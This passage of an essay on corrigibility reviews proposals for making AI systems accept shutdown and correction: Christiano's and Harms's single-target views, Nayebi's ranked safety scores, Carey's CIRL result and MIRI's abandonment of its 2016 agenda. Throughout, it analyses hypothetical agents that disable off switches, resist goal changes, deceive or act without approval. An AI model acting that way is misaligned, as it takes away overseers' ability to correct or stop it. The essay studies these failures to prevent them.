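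Taylor and colleagues wrote that their list was not exhaustive, and they never claimed that the eight topics added up to corrigibility. The toaster example is therefore an objection to treating the topics as a complete replacement for corrigibility.

### One property or several

A person who understood what the receiver was for would leave it alone because the owner needs it to stop the robot. Some researchers think designers should aim directly for a robot that acts for this reason, and expect the separate safeguards to follow.

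Christiano argued for a version of this in 2017, for agents that act on people's short-term preferences. People generally want to stay in control of their AI systems, so an agent that gets their preferences right will help them do so, without any special machinery for corrigibility. If people are unhappy with how corrigible the agent is, it must have misunderstood what they want. A robot of this kind would leave the receiver plugged in, and would plug it back in if somebody else unplugged it, because its owner would want that.

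Christiano also argued that a sufficiently corrigible agent tends to become more corrigible, because it helps people find and fix its remaining faults. He compared this to a broad basin, since designers would only have to make the agent corrigible enough at the start for it to improve from there.

Max Harms, a MIRI researcher who developed his proposal independently of the institute, agrees that corrigibility is one property but doubts that it will emerge from training on people's immediate preferences. For example, an owner who is hungry and has forgotten about the receiver may prefer fast toast. *0. CAST* (2024), short for "corrigibility as singular target", describes corrigibility as the simple source of obedience, conservatism, transparency, low impact and willingness to be shut down or modified. On this view, designers who pursue several of the 2016 topics separately are working on the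 effects of corrigibility rather than on corrigibility itself.

A corrigible agent in Harms's sense regards itself as a flawed tool and tries to give the people in charge the power to fix it. This resembles the 2016 idea of systems that "know they are flawed", but Harms also wants corrigibility to be the agent's only ultimate goal. A robot with this goal would make sandwiches because its owner had asked, and serving her would be part of being corrigible. If it also had a separate goal of making sandwiches, it would have reasons to avoid interruptions, and these could gradually outweigh its corrigibility. Harms therefore rejects even a balanced collection of desirable properties as a target.

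Yudkowsky's position has something in common with both sides. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* compares changing an AI's goals to offering somebody a pill that would make them want to commit murder. Anyone who doesn't want murders should refuse it, and most goals are likewise easier to achieve if nobody can change them. This is a reason not to expect corrigibility to come easily from any system with another goal. But Yudkowsky's list of corrigibility principles is for a limited system. According to *Jan Kulveit's Corrigibility Thoughts Distilled*, a forum post, the setting was a fictional world whose people plan to build a limited AI in an emergency, with as many safeguards as they have thought of. Harms accepts that agents with most goals would resist having them changed, but considers corrigibility almost unique in being useful without giving an agent a reason to protect itself.

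The single-property view explains the toaster example better than the 2016 list does, since one motive covers leaving the receiver alone, restoring it and reporting that it is unplugged. It is much harder to say exactly what that motive is. Harms tried to measure it with a formula for how much power a person has:

power = E[*v*(outcome if she acts on *v*)] − E[*v*(outcome if she acts on *v*′)].

Here *v* and *v*′ are two sets of values drawn at random, E is the average over such draws, and her real values are *v*′ in both terms. The formula was meant to give a high value when the outcome depends on her choices.

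In November 2025, Harms reported a serious flaw in it. Suppose a person is equally likely to want a cheese or a tuna sandwich. Getting what *v* favours is worth 1, getting the other sandwich is worth 0, and a ruined kitchen is worth −10 whichever she wants. A robot that always serves what she asks for scores 1 on the first term and 0.5 on the second, which the formula subtracts, so its total is 0.5. Another robot serves her if her request conflicts with her real values, and ruins the kitchen if it matches them. It scores −4.5 on the first term and −10 on the second, so its total is 5.5. People's requests usually do match their values, so the formula would normally reward ruining the kitchen.

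This is an error in one formula, and Harms had warned readers not to trust the mathematics. Harms still thinks corrigibility is the right target, but has become less confident in two other parts of the argument. A small change to an AI can produce a large change in its corrigibility, and the step from nearly corrigible to fully corrigible might require a completely different design, so the basin metaphor may be misleading. And without a much better theory of how minds work, developers who fix the faults they can see may end up with a system that only looks safe.

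There is also little evidence from training. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) proposed several ways to train language models for corrigibility alone, including written principles that deal only with corrigibility and attacks designed to provoke incorrigible behaviour. One method used a formal measure of corrigibility from Harms's work. Essentially no empirical work had followed when Robert Wiblin interviewed Harms that October. In *AI Corrigibility Debate* (2025), a recorded discussion with Harms, Jeremy Gillen doubted that aiming for corrigibility alone would make a superintelligent system behave better on a sufficiently early attempt.

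Most, but not all, language models of 2025 and 2026 stopped when people clearly told them to. Their developers had trained them for many goals at once, so this is weak evidence about a system with only one goal.

A robot that wanted only to be correctable could still cause trouble, for example by constantly guarding the receiver, much like the agent in the 2015 paper that keeps checking its own switch. Harms expects low impact to follow from corrigibility, because a robot that takes drastic measures makes itself harder to correct. That seems plausible, but it relies on an intuitive notion of corrigibility that nobody has yet stated precisely. Harms also warns that a corrigible AI is very vulnerable to misuse, since it would serve a bad owner as readily as a good one.

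### Several goals in a fixed order

Nayebi's proposal keeps the parts separate but ranks them, so that the task can never outweigh safety. The agent in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* adds up five scores, each with its own weight:

1. **Deference:** +1 if the agent waits for a person's approval before acting, −1 if it acts without approval or switches itself off.
2. **Switch access:** a penalty for any change in whether the off switch works.
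3. **Truthfulness:** +1 if everything the agent tells the person is true, −1 otherwise.
4. **Caution:** a penalty for changing what the agent could achieve on a range of other goals, adapted from attainable utility preservation.
5. **Usefulness:** the score for the task, which cannot go above a limit *B* or below −*B*.

If *B* is 1 and the smallest possible penalty for a lapse in caution is 0.1, weights of 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 meet the paper's conditions. Any lapse in caution then loses the agent at least 0.1 × 21 = 2.1 points, while the most it can gain on the task is 2, by moving from −1 to 1. Lying loses it 44 points and gains it at most 23 from caution and the task. Acting without approval loses it 68 points and gains it at most 67 from truthfulness, caution and the task.

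Nayebi proved that in a one-round game, an agent with such weights always waits for approval, leaves its switch alone, tells the truth, keeps its impact as low as possible, and only then maximizes the task score. The proof shows that any agent that breaks one of these rules scores lower than an otherwise identical agent that keeps it.

This design does better in the toaster example than any combination in the table except the 2016 conditions. The owner might approve a toasted sandwich without realizing that the robot will unplug the receiver. The proof does not cover this case, since it assumes that an agent that waits for approval never disables its switch. The definition of switch access does cover it, because it compares the switch after the owner's reply with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. The robot would therefore lose 23 points by unplugging the receiver, so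 it would carry the toaster to the next room instead. This works only if the robot predicts that the switch needs the receiver.

Uncertain predictions are harder to handle. If the robot thinks a plan has a 5 per cent chance of disabling the switch, the switch penalty is only 23 × 0.05, or about 1.2 points, which a large gain on the task could outweigh. A version of the paper published in February 2026 suggests rounding small caution penalties up to a fixed minimum, or ignoring those below a threshold. Rounding up would stop the robot from taking the risk, provided that the caution score covers the switch, but would also stop it from doing any task with a tiny side effect. A threshold would allow such tasks, but also some small risks.

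The result for many rounds is much weaker than the result for one. Let *γ* be the weight the agent gives to a reward one round later, relative to a reward now. The theorem requires each safety margin to be larger than anything the agent could gain in later rounds. Nayebi says that designers can arrange this through the weights alone only if *γ* is below one third, and sometimes far below. The true limit seems to be stricter, at one ninth. The margin for caution is at most the weight of caution, *α*₄, four of the weights are at least as large as *α*₄, and later rounds can be worth up to 2*γ*/(1 − *γ*) times the sum of all the weights. An agent with such a small *γ* would barely plan ahead. For larger values of *γ*, Nayebi suggests limiting the size of the rewards.

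The theorem also gives an upper bound on the chance that an imperfectly trained agent ever acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step. This bound grows with the number of rounds. If *γ* is one twentieth, the bound for ten rounds is about 540 billion times the bound for one, so it is useful only if the training errors are almost zero.

Another result, on whether the person benefits, assumes that shutting down at once does no harm on average and that she is vigilant, meaning that she stops the agent whenever her information suggests that stopping is better. In one round, she then benefits on average if the errors are small enough. Over many rounds, the paper's stated condition for its guarantee is that the average task score in every safe situation is at least *B*. Since *B* is also the highest possible score, the task would always have to go perfectly, and even then the formula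 allows no errors.

A fully corrigible agent can be harmful if the person overseeing it isn't vigilant. In Nayebi's example, acting is worth −2, shutting down is worth −1, and the person approves everything. The agent correctly waits for her approval each time, but the result is −2, which is worse than shutting down. Busy people often approve requests without reading them, so this is a serious limitation for an agent that asks before every action.

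Nayebi requires any helper agent the system creates to inherit the same five scores and weights. If an attacker changes a helper, no general method can determine whether it will ever misbehave, because such a method would also solve the halting problem, which asks whether an arbitrary program will eventually stop. However, checking an agent's behaviour over a limited number of steps is feasible.

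The first version of the paper, from July 2025, called the framework "implementable" and suggested how to estimate each score with existing language-model tools. The 2026 version's description fits the results better. It calls the framework a complete formal solution for the off-switch game, but not a turn-key solution for current language models.

The design also discourages the robot from repairing the switch, because it penalizes any change in switch access, even one that makes the switch more likely to work. If a visitor unplugs the receiver and the robot plugs it back in, the formula, read literally, would take away 23 points, because the switch would not have worked if the robot had done nothing. Penalizing only losses of access would remove this obstacle, but the robot would still need a reason to plug the receiver back in.

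## What came of the agenda at MIRI

In July 2016, Taylor and colleagues set out conditions for switching a system's objective, but they knew of no design that met them. By June 2017, Taylor had stopped working on all eight of the agenda's topics. She explained why in *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda* (Taylor 2017), a statement of her own views, not MIRI's. AAMLS is an abbreviation of the 2016 paper's title.

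### Taylor's account of the first year

Progress had been slow. Taylor had worked out concrete ideas on only one topic, ambiguity identification, and in retrospect that work looked like a dead end, though she was not highly confident of this. She and other researchers had thought about many of the remaining problems and understood them slightly better, but still vaguely. They had made no concrete progress towards solving them.

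She thought the main reason was that the problems were very difficult, and she partly blamed the way she had chosen them. She had picked topics that seemed important and plausibly solvable. Typically, an existing approach had a known flaw, and there was a vague intuition that something better was possible because people avoid that flaw. For example, a robot rewarded for what its camera shows can fool the camera, whereas a hungry person wants an actual sandwich. This is some reason to think a better method exists, but it gives a researcher little idea of how to look for one.

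Taylor contrasted this with the 2014 agenda, whose problems had come from a strong intuition that they ought to be solvable. One was logical uncertainty, or how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Before anyone had a good method, researchers could suspect that some procedure would get the probabilities right in the long run. MIRI's researchers found such a procedure, logical induction, in 2016.

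She also thought that the 2016 topics exposed more of the difficulty of alignment. The agenda assumed that designers would have powerful learning systems and tried to solve the whole problem of using them safely, including how to state their goals.

Another obstacle was that most of the topics had no clear mathematical standard for a solution. Taylor was not sure that anyone could state the problem of environmental goals mathematically. This mattered to her because she strongly preferred theory to experiments, though she called this a personal bias and did not necessarily recommend it to the whole field.

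She repeatedly found other things that seemed better to work on, including logical induction in September 2016, the disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky at the end of that year, and then a problem about prediction methods that might give rise to agents with goals of their own. From February to April 2017 she worked on strategy and on how groups of people form beliefs. She wrote that she had mostly done other things, although she was officially the agenda's lead researcher. She thought this had been mostly the right choice, but that it made the official story somewhat misleading, since MIRI had announced that she would spend most of her time on the agenda.

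Taylor also no longer gave much weight to one of the agenda's attractions, that outsiders could understand it more easily. She thought people outside alignment research were worse at telling good work from bad, so writing for them could favour worse work. She still recommended the paper to newcomers.

### MIRI's scores and departures

MIRI graded its own progress each year on a scale from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"). *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) gave scores for 2015 and 2016 and Soares's forecast for 2017. It also classified most of the work on the 2016 agenda as error tolerance or value specification. The last column of the table comes from MIRI's review of 2017, published late in 2018.

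| Research area | 2015 | 2016 | Forecast for 2017 | Result for 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty, and how an agent learns about a world that contains it | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2, as "embedded world-models" |
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| How an agent can trust successors more intelligent than itself | 3 | 4 | 1 | 4, as "robust delegation" |
| Error tolerance | 1 | 1 | 1 | No separate score |
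| Value specification | 1 | 2 | 1 | No separate score |

Error tolerance and value specification disappeared because MIRI researcher Scott Garrabrant had reorganized the 2014 agenda into four new categories. The fourth, not shown in the table, concerns keeping the parts of a system from pursuing goals of their own. In a December 2017 fundraising post, MIRI (2017) placed value learning and most of the 2016 agenda under robust delegation, which covers how to hand a task to another agent, such as an AI system or a successor, and be able to trust it. The 4 for robust delegation is based mainly on work about successors and Goodhart's law, so it is not evidence that error tolerance had improved.

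MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) reported that Taylor and LaVictoire had left that year, that four full-time researchers had joined, and that research priorities had shifted somewhat as a result. LaVictoire's departure mattered for shutdown in particular, since corrigibility was one of his three main subjects, according to Arbital's *Patrick LaVictoire*. At least one of the new researchers, Sam Eisenstat, came to work on something else. When MIRI (2017) announced his appointment in March, it described his focus as the foundations of reasoning and agency.

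In its review, MIRI acknowledged that it had reduced its focus on the 2016 agenda. It still considered the problems highly important, returned to them regularly, and had held a workshop on them in 2017, but it had found the work "less obviously tractable" than its other research.

### Carey's paper on shutdown

The review's research summary lists one paper about shutdown, Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), a reply to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' off-switch game. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the formal model behind that game.

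Carey showed that a system that is uncertain what a person wants can lose its reason to let that person switch it off if the programmers make a mistake, such as a wrong sign, in the formula that tells the system how its reward depends on what the person wants. He then tried three remedies: hard-coding obedience to a stop command, rewarding shutdown, and a simple form of utility indifference. He found that each could still violate at least one of the conditions that Soares and colleagues set in 2015.

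A sign error shows why more learning doesn't help. Suppose the sandwich robot's formula counts an allergic reaction as a gain of 10 points instead of a loss. When the owner tells the robot to stop, it correctly infers that she is allergic, which raises the score it expects from serving the sandwich. Hard-coding the robot to obey would stop it then, but a robot that knew about the code could act in a way that left nobody able to give the command.

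Carey concluded that a shutdown mechanism should work even when much of the rest of the system is faulty. He proposed a small module, simple enough for programmers to verify, that could override the system's actions. He wanted the system to have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and some small incentive to keep it. He thought it quite feasible to describe such a system within CIRL but did not do so, and he left open the problem of finding a satisfactory form of utility indifference. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a later post by other researchers, reports that the guarantee can also fail if the game is repeated, the person is not fully rational or giving feedback is a burden to her.

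The incentive to keep the module closely resembles the 2016 condition that a system should want to preserve its ability to update its objective, but Carey does not cite the 2016 agenda. He works directly from the 2015 paper, and MIRI listed his result under robust delegation, a category of its agent foundations programme. So MIRI's published work on shutdown was again part of its formal theory of agents, as it had been before 2016.

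### Did shutdown lack a test?

Taylor's post does not mention shutdown, and her complaint about missing standards applies less to shutdown than to environmental goals. Formal conditions for a shutdown button existed before the agenda. A researcher with a new objective function can put it into the 2015 model and work out whether the agent gains by pressing its button or by disabling it. Soares and colleagues found the faults in utility indifference this way, and Carey matched each failure he described to a condition on their list. Mild optimization also had a mathematical standard, since Taylor had proved that no rule with the quantilizer's guarantee scores better.

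The test for shutdown made it easy to show that a proposal failed, but it did not lead to a solution. Error tolerance still scored only 1 in 2015 and 2016.

Taylor's complaint does apply to the parts of the 2016 agenda that were harder to test. The agenda did not specify how strong a system's incentive to preserve the switch should be, or which beliefs about the switch count as reasonable. Nobody had formally stated what it means for a system to "know it is flawed".

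Her other explanation, that nobody had a strong intuition about how to solve the problems, seems to fit shutdown better, since Soares and colleagues saw a conflict between two of their own conditions. Still, MIRI did not reliably predict which problems it could solve. It wrongly forecast a 3 for error tolerance in both 2015 and 2016. For 2017 it forecast a 1 for robust delegation, which earned a 4.

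### Hard problems and too few researchers

"Less obviously tractable" could describe problems that resisted serious effort or problems that few people worked on for long. MIRI's scores don't distinguish between the two, because they measure the largest result in an area rather than results per hour of work. Soares's forecasts for 2017 likewise combined the hours MIRI planned to invest in an area with how easy he expected progress to be.

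The best evidence about any of the problems themselves concerns ambiguity identification. Taylor worked on it, wrote up her ideas in several posts and came to doubt the approach. Her doubts were tentative and concerned only that approach, and others have since proved useful results about learners that ask for help.

The evidence on shutdown is mostly about staffing. MIRI's public record shows no sustained attempt to meet the three conditions of 2016. The agenda's lead researcher spent most of the year on other subjects, and the colleague whose profile mentioned corrigibility left. Carey did not stay long either, since the 2018 conference version of *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* lists his affiliation as Ought, a different organization. The lack of a published solution from MIRI is therefore weak evidence that none exists. The record is also incomplete because MIRI increasingly kept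 its results private from early 2017.

MIRI could presumably have paid to replace the researchers who left the 2016 agenda, but it chose to hire for other work. It raised about $5.8 million in 2017, more than two and a half times as much as in 2016, and spent just under $2.1 million. It had expected to spend about $2.25 million, and it attributed the largest part of the difference to researchers on the agenda leaving, on good terms, for other projects.

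MIRI still held the assumptions behind the agenda. In the spring of 2017, its senior staff thought AGI was more likely to arrive soon than they had a year or two earlier. They also put more weight on scenarios in which it would share features with the machine learning systems of the day. Both changes made the 2016 topics more relevant.

The difficulty of these problems may have affected staffing, since Taylor suggested that it was perhaps why she had turned to other subjects. But they were hard for someone who wanted theorems. Researchers elsewhere went on to test impact measures and limits on optimization in simulations, where they could make progress without a complete mathematical statement of the problem. Their results fall well short of the guarantees that the 2016 agenda sought and do not prove that MIRI gave up too early, but they suggest that a team with different tastes would have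 found more to do.

### From agents to governments

From 2017, MIRI prioritised research that relied much more on programming and experiments, while also pursuing an expanded version of its agent foundations programme. Soares explained the change publicly in 2018 but left out many of the results. In December 2020 he wrote that the new research had also largely failed.

MIRI continued to use shutdown as one of its standard examples in public. Soares's 2017 talk at Google, which MIRI also posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, has a section on "suspend buttons". MIRI's newsletter linked to "Corrigibility", a new piece by researchers at OpenAI, in the same month that MIRI announced the departures of Taylor and LaVictoire.

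In 2020 the 2016 agenda became a chapter in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a book edited by S. Matthew Liao. The 2014 agenda had already appeared in an anthology, which Bensinger (2017) announced in *June 2017 Newsletter*. In the 2020 chapter's abstract, Taylor and colleagues still said they would cover topics that "appear tractable today". In July 2020, a MIRI staff member replied online to a claim that about half of MIRI's research since 2016 had been on its machine learning agenda. The staff member wrote that researchers still looked at the problems periodically but mostly had not found them tractable enough to justify a heavy focus.

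MIRI then shifted its main focus from technical alignment research to policy and public communication (MIRI, 2024). The shift began in 2023, and MIRI explained the new strategy in January 2024. It thought the field was very unlikely to solve alignment in time, and wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI systems smarter than people.

If governments were not ready for a halt, MIRI's second choice was for them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or stop the whole field. The switch would act on companies and their computers, and governments could use it before anybody had built a system able to resist. It would therefore not depend on solving the shutdown problem described in 2015.

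A few people at MIRI, including Harms, still write about that problem.
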